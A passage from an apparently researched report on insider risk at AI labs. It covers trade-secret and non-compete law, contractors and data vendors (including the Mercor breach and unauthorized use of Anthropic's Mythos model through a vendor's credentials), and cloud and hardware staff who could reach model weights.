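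A California appeals court rejected the doctrine in *Whyte v. Schlage Lock Co.* (2002), which concerned a sales executive who moved between two lock manufacturers. The court objected that the doctrine gives an employer an after-the-fact non-compete agreement that the employee never signed or bargained over. This is the better view, at least where the only evidence is what someone knows. The most experienced people in a field know the most secrets, so the doctrine restricts them most, even if they have done nothing wrong.

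Congress took a similar position in the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, which lets trade secret owners sue in federal court. Under the Act, a judge may not bar a person from taking a job. Any conditions on the job must rest on evidence of threatened misappropriation, "and not merely on the information the person knows". Knowledge alone can therefore make someone an insider under CISA's definition, but it doesn't justify a federal order under the Act. The two rules are compatible because a mistaken court order can deprive someone of a livelihood, a greater harm than the attention a security program wastes when it is wrong about someone. The order that kept Xuechen Li from generative AI work at OpenAI fits the Act's rule, since xAI had alleged that he copied files.

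xAI had much less success against OpenAI itself. It pointed to eight employees who had left for OpenAI at around the same time. Engadget's *xAI's trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI has been dismissed* reports that xAI accused two of them of stealing source code while they were in talks with an OpenAI recruiter, but did not say that the recruiter had told them to. After dismissing the complaint in February 2026, Judge Lin refused in March to pause the case for six months while xAI investigated. OpenAI had called the request an attempt to "bully" former employees, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026).

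On June 15 she dismissed the amended complaint and did not allow another, which ended the suit in the trial court. She held that asking a new hire about past work does not amount to encouraging trade secret theft, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports. xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used its confidential information, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*. Under this ruling, a lab has a weak claim against a competitor that hires its researchers and asks them ordinary questions, unless the lab has evidence that the competitor knew it was getting secrets. A researcher who reveals a secret in answering can still be personally liable.

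### Duties that outlast the job

People who have handled classified information face much stricter rules. The US government requires them to sign a nondisclosure agreement that normally binds them for life. The CIA also requires its officers to submit their writing for review before they publish it. In 1977, Frank Snepp, a former officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it. The government conceded, for the purposes of the case, that the book contained no classified information. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court held that he had still broken his agreement and awarded the government his profits from the book.

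A former officer bound to silence can still work for someone else, and she may find it hard to keep what she knows out of that work. Congress has separately barred people who leave certain US intelligence posts from doing national security, intelligence or military work for a foreign government for at least 30 months, unless they get a waiver. The ban resembles the order against Redmond, except that it applies to everyone who held such a post, and staff can know about it before they take the post.

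*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests studying rules of this kind as precedents for guarding AI methods. One is the "born secret" doctrine, which classifies information about nuclear weapons design from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen thinks of it. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* doubts that such controls would last and notes that regulators would have trouble knowing which ideas to restrict.

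Another reason to prefer a time limit to a lifelong duty is that AI methods become outdated. At the eight-month rate, a company relying on methods that were 30 months old would need about 13 times as much computing power as one using current methods. By then a ban would have achieved most of its purpose. A lifelong duty would keep restricting researchers long after the methods had lost most of their value, and a cautious former employee might stay silent even about methods that other labs had since published.

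### What AI developers do

Confidentiality agreements are the standard protection. In *Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector*, the law firm Fenwick also advises AI companies to watch valuable employees more closely when they sell shares or start interviewing, and to ask departing employees for sworn exit certifications. It recommends that new staff from competitors declare that they have brought no confidential information with them. These statements work well for files but badly for memory, because a researcher cannot honestly swear that she remembers nothing confidential.

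A delay between jobs deals more directly with what researchers remember. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind held some of its staff in Britain to non-compete terms of up to a year while continuing to pay them. Google said that it used such clauses selectively. If the computing power needed halves every eight months, a researcher who waits a year arrives with methods that need nearly three times the computing power of current ones. The employer pays a full salary during the wait, and the researcher loses a year of practice in a fast-moving field.

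California makes nearly all employee non-competes void, including, since 2024, those signed in other states. A lab there can offer a researcher money to stay, but it generally cannot stop her from resigning and immediately joining a competitor. A federal rule against non-competes never took effect, because a Texas judge set it aside in 2024 and the Federal Trade Commission dropped its appeal the following year. Whether non-competes are enforceable elsewhere in the United States therefore still depends on state law.

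Compartments are the only one of these measures that limits what people remember, because they keep people from learning it in the first place. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate them with a data researcher, Dr. Chen, who needs to know how a secret training recipe responds to different mixtures of data. In a lab with no compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. In a lab with a need-to-know rule, the recipe's owners send her a summary of the part that affects her work. At the next level, the recipe has a codeword, and a system logs the summary's transfer and raises an alert. If Dr. Chen then leaves, she knows how the recipe behaves but not how to reproduce it. Similarly, the Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI staff working on the o1 model had to check that colleagues belonged to the project's "tent" before discussing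 it in shared offices.

Compartments don't limit what the people who developed the recipe know, and competitors most want to hire those people. Compartments also slow research, because good ideas often come from combining work in different areas. The RAND experts largely agreed that strong compartments are effective but burdensome, and disagreed about whether the protection justified the burden.

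### Lost mobility and silenced critics

Labs have reasons besides security to want people to stay. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes frequent departures that interrupt projects and unsettle colleagues, while companies pay repeatedly to recruit the same small group of researchers. A lab can easily present its wish to keep staff as a security concern. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites legal scholars who warn that overly broad confidentiality agreements work like non-competes, because people become afraid to use their general skills.

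Restricting researchers' movement between employers also harms industry and government. The legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that Silicon Valley overtook the technology firms around Boston partly because California did not enforce non-competes, which let knowledge spread between companies. Governments also benefit when researchers can move freely. Paul Christiano, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, became head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024, and he was useful there partly because he had worked inside a lab.

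Agreements meant to protect secrets can also silence critics. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticize the company, and had told them they could lose shares they had already earned if they refused. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence in the company's approach to safety, refused to sign, although the shares made up most of his family's wealth. After the report, Sam Altman apologized, and OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested shares and released most former employees from the promise. The argument that researchers remain insiders because of what they remember does not justify such a term, since a lab can forbid a former researcher to reveal a training method without forbidding her to say she thinks the lab is reckless.

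Cases are harder when the criticism depends on a secret, such as a dangerous ability in an unreleased model. The Defend Trade Secrets Act protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. It does not protect someone who takes the same information to a journalist, and it helps little if the danger they want to report is legal.

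## Contractors and vendors' workers

The agency contractor (D) and the data vendor's worker (E) both see a lab's confidential work every day, but another company pays them. Most of the schemes described so far classify such workers by affiliation or by access. Parts of US law instead use a control test, which depends on whether the organization directs a person's work, regardless of who pays for it.

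### Two kinds of trusted business partner

CERT's category for these workers is the trusted business partner, which Weiland, Moore and colleagues (2010) define in *Spotlight On* as an outside organization or individual contracted to perform a service that requires authorized access to proprietary data, critical files or internal infrastructure. The category includes a firm that handles a company's billing, because it needs the customer records, but not the company's bank, because the company is only the bank's customer. O'Reilly's *Conclusion and Miscellaneous Issues* shows that CERT's later handbook keeps this definition.

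The category covers two very different relationships. Consultants, temporary staff and contracted employees, including the agency contractor, have an individual relationship with the organization and work for it much as its own employees do. In an organizational relationship, an outside firm takes over a whole function, such as a help desk, and its staff do the work. The data vendor's worker belongs to this second group.

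CERT's database then held more than 300 insider cases. Weiland and colleagues found 45 that involved partners, and the two groups had little in common.

| | Individual relationship (34 cases) | Organizational relationship (11 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Held a technical job | 79% | 27% |
| Committed sabotage | 65% | 0% |
| Stole intellectual property | 24% | 18% |
| Committed fraud | 12% | 82% |
| Used authorized access | 38% | 100% |

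The study's typical organizational case is a badly paid claims processor. A client had given her employer ten accounts on its network, and she noticed that expedited claims skipped the usual second approval. She worked with her boyfriend and his friends to file more than 60 false claims, which took no technical skill and stayed within her permissions. The fraud cost the client over $75,000 before one of its managers noticed the pattern in an audit.

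In a typical individual case, a small company hired a contractor to replace its only systems administrator. The company promised him a permanent job, changed its mind after he came in late and threatened a manager, and then asked him to train the person who would get the job. He created a false administrator account and planted a program that would have crippled the network a week after he left. His replacement found the account in the remote access logs. The contractor was in effect an employee with a grievance, and Weiland and colleagues note that such sabotage follows the same pattern whether an employee or a partner commits it. Most people in this group got in by unauthorized means, such as using a colleague's account or one that the organization should have closed.

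The percentages are rough because eleven cases are very few and the study's text and table disagree in places. The text gives revenge as the motive in 66 percent of individual cases, but the table gives 53 percent. The table also places about half of the individual group's attacks at the partner's site, while the text places a similar share at the victim's site. The text is probably right about the location, since these people usually work on the client's premises.

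Weiland and colleagues compared their count with a survey in which executives had called contractors and temporary staff the greatest internal risk. Only about 10 percent of CERT's cases involved these workers, so employees were responsible for more of them. But this compares numbers of cases, not rates. If contractors made up 5 percent of the workforce, they were about twice as likely as employees to appear in the database, but if they made up 20 percent, they were less than half as likely. Without the workforce figures, the study neither confirms nor refutes the executives' view.

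In the five organizational cases with a known loss, the median loss was $75,000 and the average was $3 million. A help desk worker who ordered replacement parts and sold them on eBay cost one organization $4.7 million.

In one case, a telecommunications company used an outside law firm, which subcontracted work to a document imaging company, where an employee's nephew was helping out unofficially. The nephew, a student, posted the telecommunications company's trade secrets online. Weiland and colleagues recommend that contracts restrict subcontracting and pass the customer's security terms down to every subcontractor. Such terms would have been hard to apply to the nephew because no company in the chain employed him.

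### Who directs the work

Under the privacy rules of HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, a hospital's "workforce" includes employees, volunteers, trainees and anyone else whose work is under its direct control, "whether or not they are paid" by the hospital. The hospital must train these people, discipline those who break its privacy rules, and have procedures for ending their access when they leave.

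An outside firm that handles patient records for a hospital is a "business associate". The hospital must sign a contract with the firm that limits the firm's use of the records and requires it to protect them and report breaches. The firm's staff are part of the firm's workforce, so an organization is responsible for training and disciplining each person who handles the records. Since 2013, business associates and their subcontractors have also answered directly to federal regulators.

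A contractor who works at a desk in the hospital could count as either a member of its workforce or a business associate. When the health department issued the privacy rule in 2000, it said that the hospital could choose. If there was no business associate contract, the department would assume that the contractor belonged to the workforce, which would make the hospital responsible for that person.

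The control test identifies who has to manage a person, but it is a poor guide to how much harm that person could do. Under this test, a hospital's workforce includes a volunteer who delivers flowers but not a billing firm's database administrator who can read every patient's record.

### Temporary insiders

Insider-trading law covers some of the same people, depending on why they received a secret. A company's officers owe a duty to its shareholders and may not trade on secrets they learn in the job. In *Dirks v. SEC* (1983), the Supreme Court considered the case of Raymond Dirks, an analyst who had heard from a former officer of an insurance company that its assets were largely fraudulent. Dirks investigated and told his clients, some of whom sold their shares. The Court overturned the SEC's censure of Dirks because the former officer had wanted to expose the fraud, not to profit from it.

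Under footnote 14 of the opinion, outsiders such as lawyers, accountants, consultants and the bankers who underwrite share sales can take on the same duty as officers if they enter a "special confidential relationship" with the company and receive information solely for its purposes. The company must also expect them to keep the information confidential, and the relationship must at least imply that they will. Lawyers now call such people temporary insiders.

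This knowledge test is more careful than CISA's, because knowledge counts only if the company shared it in confidence and for its own purposes. Dirks knew a lot about the insurance company but was not its insider, because it had entrusted nothing to him.

A temporary insider owes this duty only to the company that shared information in confidence. James O'Hagan was a partner at a law firm whose client was planning to bid for Pillsbury, a food company. He bought Pillsbury shares and options and made more than $4 million. He was not Pillsbury's temporary insider, since Pillsbury had told him nothing. In 1997 the Supreme Court held him liable on a different theory, that he had deceived his own firm and its client by secretly using their information. Similarly, a worker at a data vendor that serves several rival labs could owe a duty of confidence to one lab while holding information that affects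 another.

### What a vendor has to report

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a catalog of security controls for federal systems, SP 800-53, which many private firms also follow. Control PS-7, on external personnel, requires an organization to set and document security requirements for its providers' staff, make the providers comply with its personnel policies, and check that they do. Providers must also tell the organization, within a period it chooses, when a worker who has its credentials, badges or system privileges transfers or leaves.

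The notice matters because the provider often cannot cancel what the customer issued, such as the government identity card that Muneeb Akhter still had after his employer fired him. But a worker who has only a login to her own employer's platform may hold nothing that triggers the notice. A customer that wants to be told when she leaves has to ask for that separately.

### The legal price of treating contractors as staff

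Security teams generally want contractors to get the same training, supervision and monitoring as employees. Employment lawyers have reason to object, because a company that directs contractors closely enough can legally become their employer and owe them benefits.

In the late 1980s, Microsoft hired a group of freelancers who signed agreements saying that they were independent contractors and would get no benefits. They worked on site with regular employees, under the same supervisors and for the same core hours, and carried Microsoft card keys. After the tax authorities decided that they were employees, the workers sued for benefits. In *Vizcaino v. Microsoft* (1997), the Ninth Circuit held that they qualified for the company's stock purchase plan despite the agreements. Two years later, the court held that workers supplied by temporary agencies could also be Microsoft's employees. Microsoft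 settled in 2000 for about $97 million.

Microsoft later limited how long agency workers could stay and made them take a break of several months before returning. Limits like these reduce the legal risk but add a security problem, because each forced break is another departure for which the company must close accounts and cancel keys.

Under the 2020 rule that the National Labor Relations Board uses for union matters, a company is a joint employer of another firm's workers only if it has substantial direct and immediate control over essential terms of employment such as pay, hours, hiring, dismissal and supervision. A broader 2023 rule would have counted indirect control and control that a company had but never used, but a Texas judge set it aside before it took effect. Tax, benefits and wage laws have their own tests, so a company can be an employer under one law and not another.

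The 2020 rule leaves room for security measures. A company may set minimal standards for hiring and conduct, or refuse to let a particular worker continue on its contract. A lab can therefore require background checks and have someone removed from its work without much risk under this rule. Daily management is riskier. A company can tell another firm's workers what to do, and where and when, without controlling their supervision, but regularly telling them how to do it can count as control. In 2023 the board applied the rule and found that Google jointly employed contractors whom the outsourcing firm Cognizant supplied to work on YouTube Music. An appeals court later vacated the board's order as moot because Google's contract with Cognizant had ended.

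### The breach at Mercor

Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for AI developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In spring 2026 it was one of thousands of companies affected when a hacking group called TeamPCP planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free software library that connects applications to AI services. The code collected credentials from the systems that installed it. The attackers were outsiders, and none of the accounts of the attack accuses a Mercor worker of helping them.

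The size of the theft is uncertain. Hackers using the name Lapsus$ said they had up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, attributes this claim to the hackers and notes that Mercor did not answer questions about it. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) attributes roughly the same figure to Mercor's findings, but traces the details to court filings and the hackers' statements.

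The labs worried more about what the data could reveal. They keep the datasets that vendors make for them secret because a competitor could use them to learn how a model was trained. According to AI News' *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After Data Breach Puts AI Industry Secrets* (2026), a repost of a WIRED report, Meta stopped all its work with Mercor indefinitely. OpenAI continued its projects while it investigated what the breach had exposed. It was unclear whether the data would help a competitor much, but Mercor served several rivals, so a single break-in could expose secrets from all of them.

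The breach also affected Mercor's contractors. Those on Meta's projects could not log hours, and a project lead told them only that Mercor was "currently reassessing the project scope", AI News reports. Several contractors sued over their exposed data, which allegedly included recorded job interviews, facial biometrics and screenshots of their computers, according to teiss' *Mercor faces class action lawsuits after data breach exposes contractor information*. One suit also alleges that Mercor monitored contractors' computers and shared the results with clients, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *USA AI startup Mercor sued over hiring practices and contractors data handling*. Mercor disputes the claims.

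Screenshots can help a vendor catch a worker who is copying a client's material, but they also contain that material, so a hacker who steals them may see what the worker saw. A lab that received the screenshots could watch workers it otherwise cannot see, but a court might treat this closer supervision as evidence of control.

### Unauthorized users of Mythos

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release generally. It gave access to a dozen launch partners and about 40 other organizations so they could secure their own software. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement. Bloomberg relied on an unnamed person and on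 documentation it had seen, and the group gave it a live demonstration.

One member of the forum worked for a contractor of Anthropic's. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that the contractor evaluates Anthropic's models and that the group used this member's credentials. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) says more cautiously that the worker appears to have been involved "at least in part". Neither article establishes that the worker's job included Mythos. The group reportedly had to guess where the model was, which suggests that the job did not include it and that credentials meant for other work gave access to more than Anthropic or the vendor intended.

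Accounts also differ on what helped the group guess. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) says the group used information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor. SiliconANGLE also mentions details from the Mercor breach, whereas The Next Web mentions only the group's familiarity with how Anthropic had set up other models. If Mercor's data did help, a break-in at one vendor made it easier to misuse access held through another. Neither vendor could have seen the whole risk, and Anthropic could have seen it only by checking what Mercor's files revealed about its other systems.

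Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". (PYMNTS's *Anthropic Investigates Uninvited Access to Mythos AI Model* has "third-party vendors" instead.) Anthropic said it had no evidence that the activity had gone beyond the vendor or affected its own systems, but it did not confirm the group's full account. Bloomberg's source said the group could also use other unreleased Anthropic models, which would be consistent with Anthropic's statement if the vendor's environment gave access to those models too.

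None of the reports indicates that anyone copied the model weights. The group could send requests to Mythos and read its answers only while it had access, which Anthropic could end. According to Bloomberg's source, the group did not use the model for cybersecurity work. The Next Web attributes this to the group's curiosity about new models, while SiliconANGLE attributes it to a wish to avoid detection.

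The two weeks of regular use worried some security professionals more than the break-in did. In IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026), Jake Williams, who advises the research firm's clients, argued that a company with such a dangerous model should have been excellent at detecting unusual use. Summer Fowler, another of the firm's advisers, recommended treating outside testing and hosting like privileged access to a company's live systems, with a separate environment for each vendor, credentials that expire quickly, and logs of which model each person used. Expiring credentials would not have stopped a worker who was still employed, but the logs might have revealed him.

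David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was nearly inevitable because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. For example, if 2,600 people could use the model and each had a one in 1,000 chance of letting someone else in, the chance of at least one leak would be about 93 percent. Lindner also said, without giving evidence, that China must already have breached the model. The reported route ran through a contractor, not through one of the companies that Anthropic had chosen to receive Mythos.

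Anthropic went ahead with wider releases on June 9, giving the public Fable 5, a model of the same class, and vetted partners Mythos 5 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public*). Three days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic disabled them for everyone. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) attributes the order to a weakness Amazon researchers found in Fable 5's safeguards and to fears of Chinese access, not to the vendor incident in April. Anthropic restored the models on July 1, according to Lawfare's October 2026 analysis *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*.

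The order also covered Anthropic employees who were not US citizens, so for those weeks a foreign engineer who had helped build Mythos 5 was legally an outsider to it, while an American contractor was not.

### Bribes at Coinbase's support centers

The Coinbase case is closer to the organizational cases in CERT's study. In May 2025 Coinbase, a large US cryptocurrency exchange, disclosed that criminals had bribed customer support workers outside the United States to copy customers' data. The data included names, addresses and images of identity documents, but no passwords or keys to customers' funds. The criminals used it to pose as Coinbase and trick customers into handing over cryptocurrency. They also demanded $20 million from Coinbase to keep quiet. Coinbase refused and offered the same sum as a reward for information leading to the criminals' arrest and conviction.

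The breach affected 69,461 customers, and Coinbase estimated that it would cost between $180 million and $400 million. Reuters reported that some of the workers were at an office in India run by TaskUs, an outsourcing firm, where staff had caught an employee photographing her work screen with her phone. A later court filing alleged that hackers paid her $200 a picture.

Like the claims processor, these workers had ordinary support jobs, permission to see the data and a financial motive. But the claims processor could only steal small sums through one client's payment system, while the support workers sold information that other criminals could use against thousands of people. CERT's median loss of $75,000 is therefore a poor guide to the risk from a vendor's worker who can see data that someone would buy.

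The Mythos case does not fit this pattern. No report says anyone paid the contractor's worker, and CERT's table does not list curiosity as a motive.

Coinbase told regulators that in the months before the ransom demand, it had caught support workers looking at data without a business reason, through its own monitoring, and had dismissed them. It could detect this because it could see what the workers did with its customers' records. A lab doesn't have that advantage if a data vendor's workers use only the vendor's platform, unless the vendor shares its logs. Even then, the logs would not show whether a worker had taken a photograph with a phone.

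### The contractor and the data worker

The rules in this section give the following answers for the two workers.

| Rule | D. Agency contractor | E. Data vendor's worker |
|---|---|---|
| CERT's partner category | Insider, individual relationship | Insider, organizational relationship |
| HIPAA's control test, applied to a lab | Part of the lab's workforce | Part of the vendor's workforce |
| *Dirks*, footnote 14 | Temporary insider | Probably a temporary insider |
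| NIST control PS-7 | Agency reports his departure | No automatic report |
| Labor board's 2020 rule | Lab may be a joint employer | Lab is probably not an employer |

The control test settles the contractor's case, which an affiliation test left open. A lab manager directs his work every day, so the lab is in the best position to train him, watch for grievances and notice changes in his behavior, while the agency may see only his timesheets. CERT's evidence supports managing him as an employee, since people in his position mostly committed the same kind of sabotage as disgruntled employees. The lab also has to plan for the end of his contract as carefully as for a resignation, and it should not promise him a permanent job it may not offer.

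The same facts make the lab more likely to be his legal employer. The lab can reduce that risk by leaving his pay, benefits and discipline to the agency, but it would be unwise to stop supervising someone who works on its code. If his role needs close daily direction for years, hiring him may be cheaper than defending the arrangement.

The data vendor's worker is harder to classify, because the lab can control her work without speaking to her. She judges each answer by following detailed rating instructions, perhaps dozens of pages long, and the lab may reject work that doesn't follow them. The vendor's managers still assign her tasks and can dismiss her, so it is the vendor that can supervise her directly. Her duty of confidence would probably come through the vendor too, since she may not know which lab's secrets she is seeing.

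If the lab treats a vendor's worker as the vendor's insider, and therefore the vendor's responsibility, it is relying on safeguards it has not seen. It can ask the vendor to keep each client's projects separate and to report when workers leave the lab's projects. It can also limit what workers see, for instance by removing project names and giving each worker only a small part of a dataset. These limits would still help if the vendor's safeguards failed, as Mercor's did.

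## Staff of cloud and hardware providers

The data vendor's worker (E) does work that the lab asked for, but the cloud administrator (F) and the data-center technician (G) look after machines for their own employers, and the lab's model is one of many things running on those machines. The lab neither vets these two nor directs their work, so they are not insiders under the control test. Definitions based on access don't clearly include or exclude them. How much harm they could do depends on how rented machines work.

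### What each role can reach

A lab that rents computing power usually runs its software in virtual machines. Each one behaves like a separate computer but shares a physical machine, the host, which the provider controls through software called the hypervisor. The processors need a model's weights in unencrypted form to run it. Methods for computing on encrypted numbers are still too slow for large models, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI lab Anthropic. Encrypting the weights on disk therefore protects them only until the model starts.

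A support engineer handling a customer's request for help normally sees the request, some error logs and the customer's settings. For a difficult fault, she may ask for a memory dump, which is a copy of what a machine held in memory when it failed. If the machine was running a model, the dump could include part of the weights or users' conversations.

A host administrator has far more power. Cohere's *Security Model*, which describes a product from the Canadian AI developer, says that without special protection, the company that supplies the machines "can read anything in host memory". The administrator needs no password from the lab, and the lab's logs would not show this access because they record only what happens inside its virtual machines. Providers also have a control plane, a set of administrative tools that can copy, reconfigure or shut down a customer's machines from outside.

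A data-center technician has physical access to the hardware. She can't read a failed drive if the lab encrypted it, but she could attach a device to a running machine. The model's size limits what she could get by reading memory directly. An NVIDIA H100, a common AI processor, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a model with a trillion one-byte weights needs at least 13 H100s. If she somehow copied one processor's memory, she would have about 8 percent of the model.

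A firmware signer works for a chip or server manufacturer and may never visit a data center. Firmware is the low-level software that runs a device before the operating system starts, and devices generally accept an update only if it carries the manufacturer's digital signature. Someone who can produce that signature could make thousands of machines accept a malicious update as genuine. The signer would still need somebody to install it, but providers routinely install signed updates.

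The chip maker sends a field engineer when the provider cannot fix a fault itself. The engineer has the same physical access as a technician, plus diagnostic tools and knowledge of the chip's debugging functions, and may take faulty parts away.

If a security team tested for access by listing badges and accounts, it would probably find the technician but miss the firmware signer, who could affect many more machines.

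### Whose machines hold the models

Anthropic has published the most about its hosts, because it had to describe them to investors before selling shares to the public. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, lists Amazon, Google and Microsoft as Anthropic's three main cloud suppliers. Anthropic describes Amazon as its primary cloud provider and training partner, and offers Claude to customers through all three clouds. Between May and October 2026, Anthropic also agreed to rent up to $120.5 billion of computing power from SpaceX through 2029.

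Several of these hosts compete with Anthropic. Google develops the Gemini models, and SpaceX owns xAI, which Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) ranks among Anthropic's rivals. Anthropic has taken all the capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data center in Memphis, which has more than 220,000 processors according to Ji's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. Anthropic said the extra capacity would let it raise its products' usage limits, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026). Anthropic has to load Claude's weights onto machines in a competitor's building to serve users from Memphis.

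In its prospectus, Anthropic warned that its cloud suppliers might put their own computing needs first, and might "gain insight" into its business that could help them compete. A supplier can do this without reading any weights, because it can see how many machines a customer rents, how much power they draw and when a large job begins. Forlini reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft have also invested in Anthropic and buy its models. This gives the companies reasons not to steal from it, but those reasons would matter much less to an individual administrator who had been offered a bribe.

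Anthropic plans to rely less on these companies through its Anthropic Direct program, with rent payments of $125.2 billion over five-year leases. Its partners will find the sites and the power, and will manage the data centers. This may remove a competitor's administrators, but another company's technicians will still work inside the buildings.

OpenAI also rents computing capacity from several providers, including Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and announced a $38 billion agreement with Amazon in November 2025. Google mostly runs Gemini in its own data centers. A Google employee who administers machines there is an insider by any definition when the machines run Gemini, but an unclear case when Anthropic rents them.

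Spreading a model across hosts protects a lab if one of them fails or raises its prices, but it gives thieves more places to steal the weights from. If the staff of each host had a 1 percent chance per year of stealing the weights, a lab with copies at four hosts would face an annual risk of nearly 4 percent.

### Paige Thompson and Capital One

Paige Thompson, who stole Capital One's data in 2019, had been a systems engineer on S3, the Amazon Web Services (AWS) storage service where the bank kept its data. She left AWS in 2016, according to SiliconANGLE's *Former AWS employee convicted in 2019 Capital One hack* (2022). She began hacking more than two years later, according to the Ninth Circuit's account of the facts in *United States v. Thompson* (2025). News reports still often describe the theft as the work of a cloud insider.

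She wrote a script that scanned millions of public internet addresses belonging to AWS customers for badly configured systems. When she found one, she extracted its security credentials, then used them to log in as the customer and copy the data they gave access to. She obtained credentials from at least 200 organizations and data from at least 30 of them, including the personal details of 98 million Americans, taken from Capital One. She also created new servers on her victims' accounts and used them to mine cryptocurrency, leaving the victims to pay for the computing.

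In June 2019 Thompson sent messages about the theft to a security professional, who alerted Capital One. A jury convicted her in 2022 on seven counts, including wire fraud. *Former Seattle tech worker convicted of wire fraud and computer intrusions*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Western District of Washington, also reports that Capital One paid an $80 million fine and $190 million to settle customers' lawsuits. The trial judge sentenced Thompson to the roughly 100 days she had already served and five years of probation. The Ninth Circuit rejected this sentence as unreasonably lenient, but the same judge again sentenced her to time served, with five years of supervised release, CyberScoop reports.

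TechRadar's *Former Amazon employee convicted of Capital One hack*, citing CNBC, reports that Thompson "used her position within the firm", but she no longer worked at Amazon at the time of the hack. Whether her past job made her an insider depends on the definition and on whether the question is about Amazon or Capital One.

Amazon could call her an insider under the CISA, NPSA and INSA definitions, because she once had authorized access to its systems. CERT's newer definition probably doesn't cover her, because she did not use the access Amazon had given her. Under VERIS, she is an external actor and her action is Hacking.

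Capital One has a much weaker case for calling her an insider. It had never employed her or given her permission to see anything, and nothing in the court's account indicates that her old job had let her read the bank's data. Her knowledge of Amazon's systems may have made the work easier, but a skilled stranger could have followed the same steps, because she scanned public addresses and AWS publishes instructions on how its rented machines obtain credentials.

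If Thompson had still worked at Amazon and had run the same script at home in the evenings, an analyst at Capital One might have recorded her as a partner, even though her job would have contributed no more to the theft than it actually did. For a lab, the useful question about a provider's current or former employee is whether the job supplied the access or knowledge that the attack required. Thompson got her access through the customers' own mistakes, and a lab can make the same mistakes on any cloud.

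### Digital escorts

Microsoft's work for the US Defense Department raises the opposite difficulty, because the engineers involved were current staff whose work affected the customer's systems although they formally had no access to them. The department requires anyone who handles its sensitive data to be a US citizen, national or permanent resident, but Microsoft maintains its cloud with engineers around the world. In July 2025 ProPublica, an American investigative news organization, revealed that Microsoft had used "digital escorts" for nearly a decade to reconcile this requirement with its global workforce.

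An engineer in China filed a request to do maintenance. An escort in the United States, a citizen with a security clearance, picked up the request and met the engineer in a video call. The engineer sent commands, and the escort pasted them into the government's system. One staffing company had about 50 escorts, who handled hundreds of these sessions a month with engineers and developers in China. It had advertised the job at a starting wage of $18 an hour, with technical skills preferred but not essential.

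Critics objected that most escorts could not understand what they were pasting. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, said an escort would "have no idea" if a script named fix_servers.sh did something malicious. An escort who still did the job said such an attack would certainly be discovered, but perhaps only after it had done damage. US guidelines for on-site maintenance already called for escorts with technical qualifications. Chinese law added to the concern because it would make it hard for engineers in China to refuse a direct request from the security services.

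Microsoft replied that its global workers had no direct access to customers' data or systems, that it trained the escorts, and that an employee in the United States reviewed requests. Pradeep Nair, a former vice president who helped develop the idea, pointed to audit logs and called the remaining risk minimal. Erickson thought the engineers could disrupt only a limited range of systems. ProPublica did not find that any of the engineers had attacked the government. But logs are most useful to someone who can tell a harmful command from a harmless one, and the arrangement relied on people without that skill to stop harmful commands.

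Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth quickly responded that foreign engineers from any country "should NEVER be allowed to maintain or access DoD systems", ProPublica reported, and Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for the department's cloud. Microsoft had said it disclosed the escorts to the government, but ProPublica obtained a security plan that did not mention foreign engineers or Microsoft's operations in China. In August Hegseth announced a formal letter of concern, an outside audit, and an investigation into whether the engineers had inserted anything harmful. Despite Hegseth's earlier statement, the department told ProPublica that foreign engineers with escorts might still be an acceptable risk, depending partly on their country.

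New rules in September allowed only personnel from "non-adversarial countries" and required escorts to be technically qualified in the system concerned. Providers must also log who the escort and the engineer were, where the engineer came from and which commands they ran, according to ProPublica. In December Congress wrote the ban into law for individuals from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. ProPublica describes a ban on anyone based in those countries, while GovWin's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* describes a ban on their citizens. A ban based on citizenship would cover a Chinese citizen working in Seattle but not a French citizen working in Shanghai, and a ban based on location would do the reverse.

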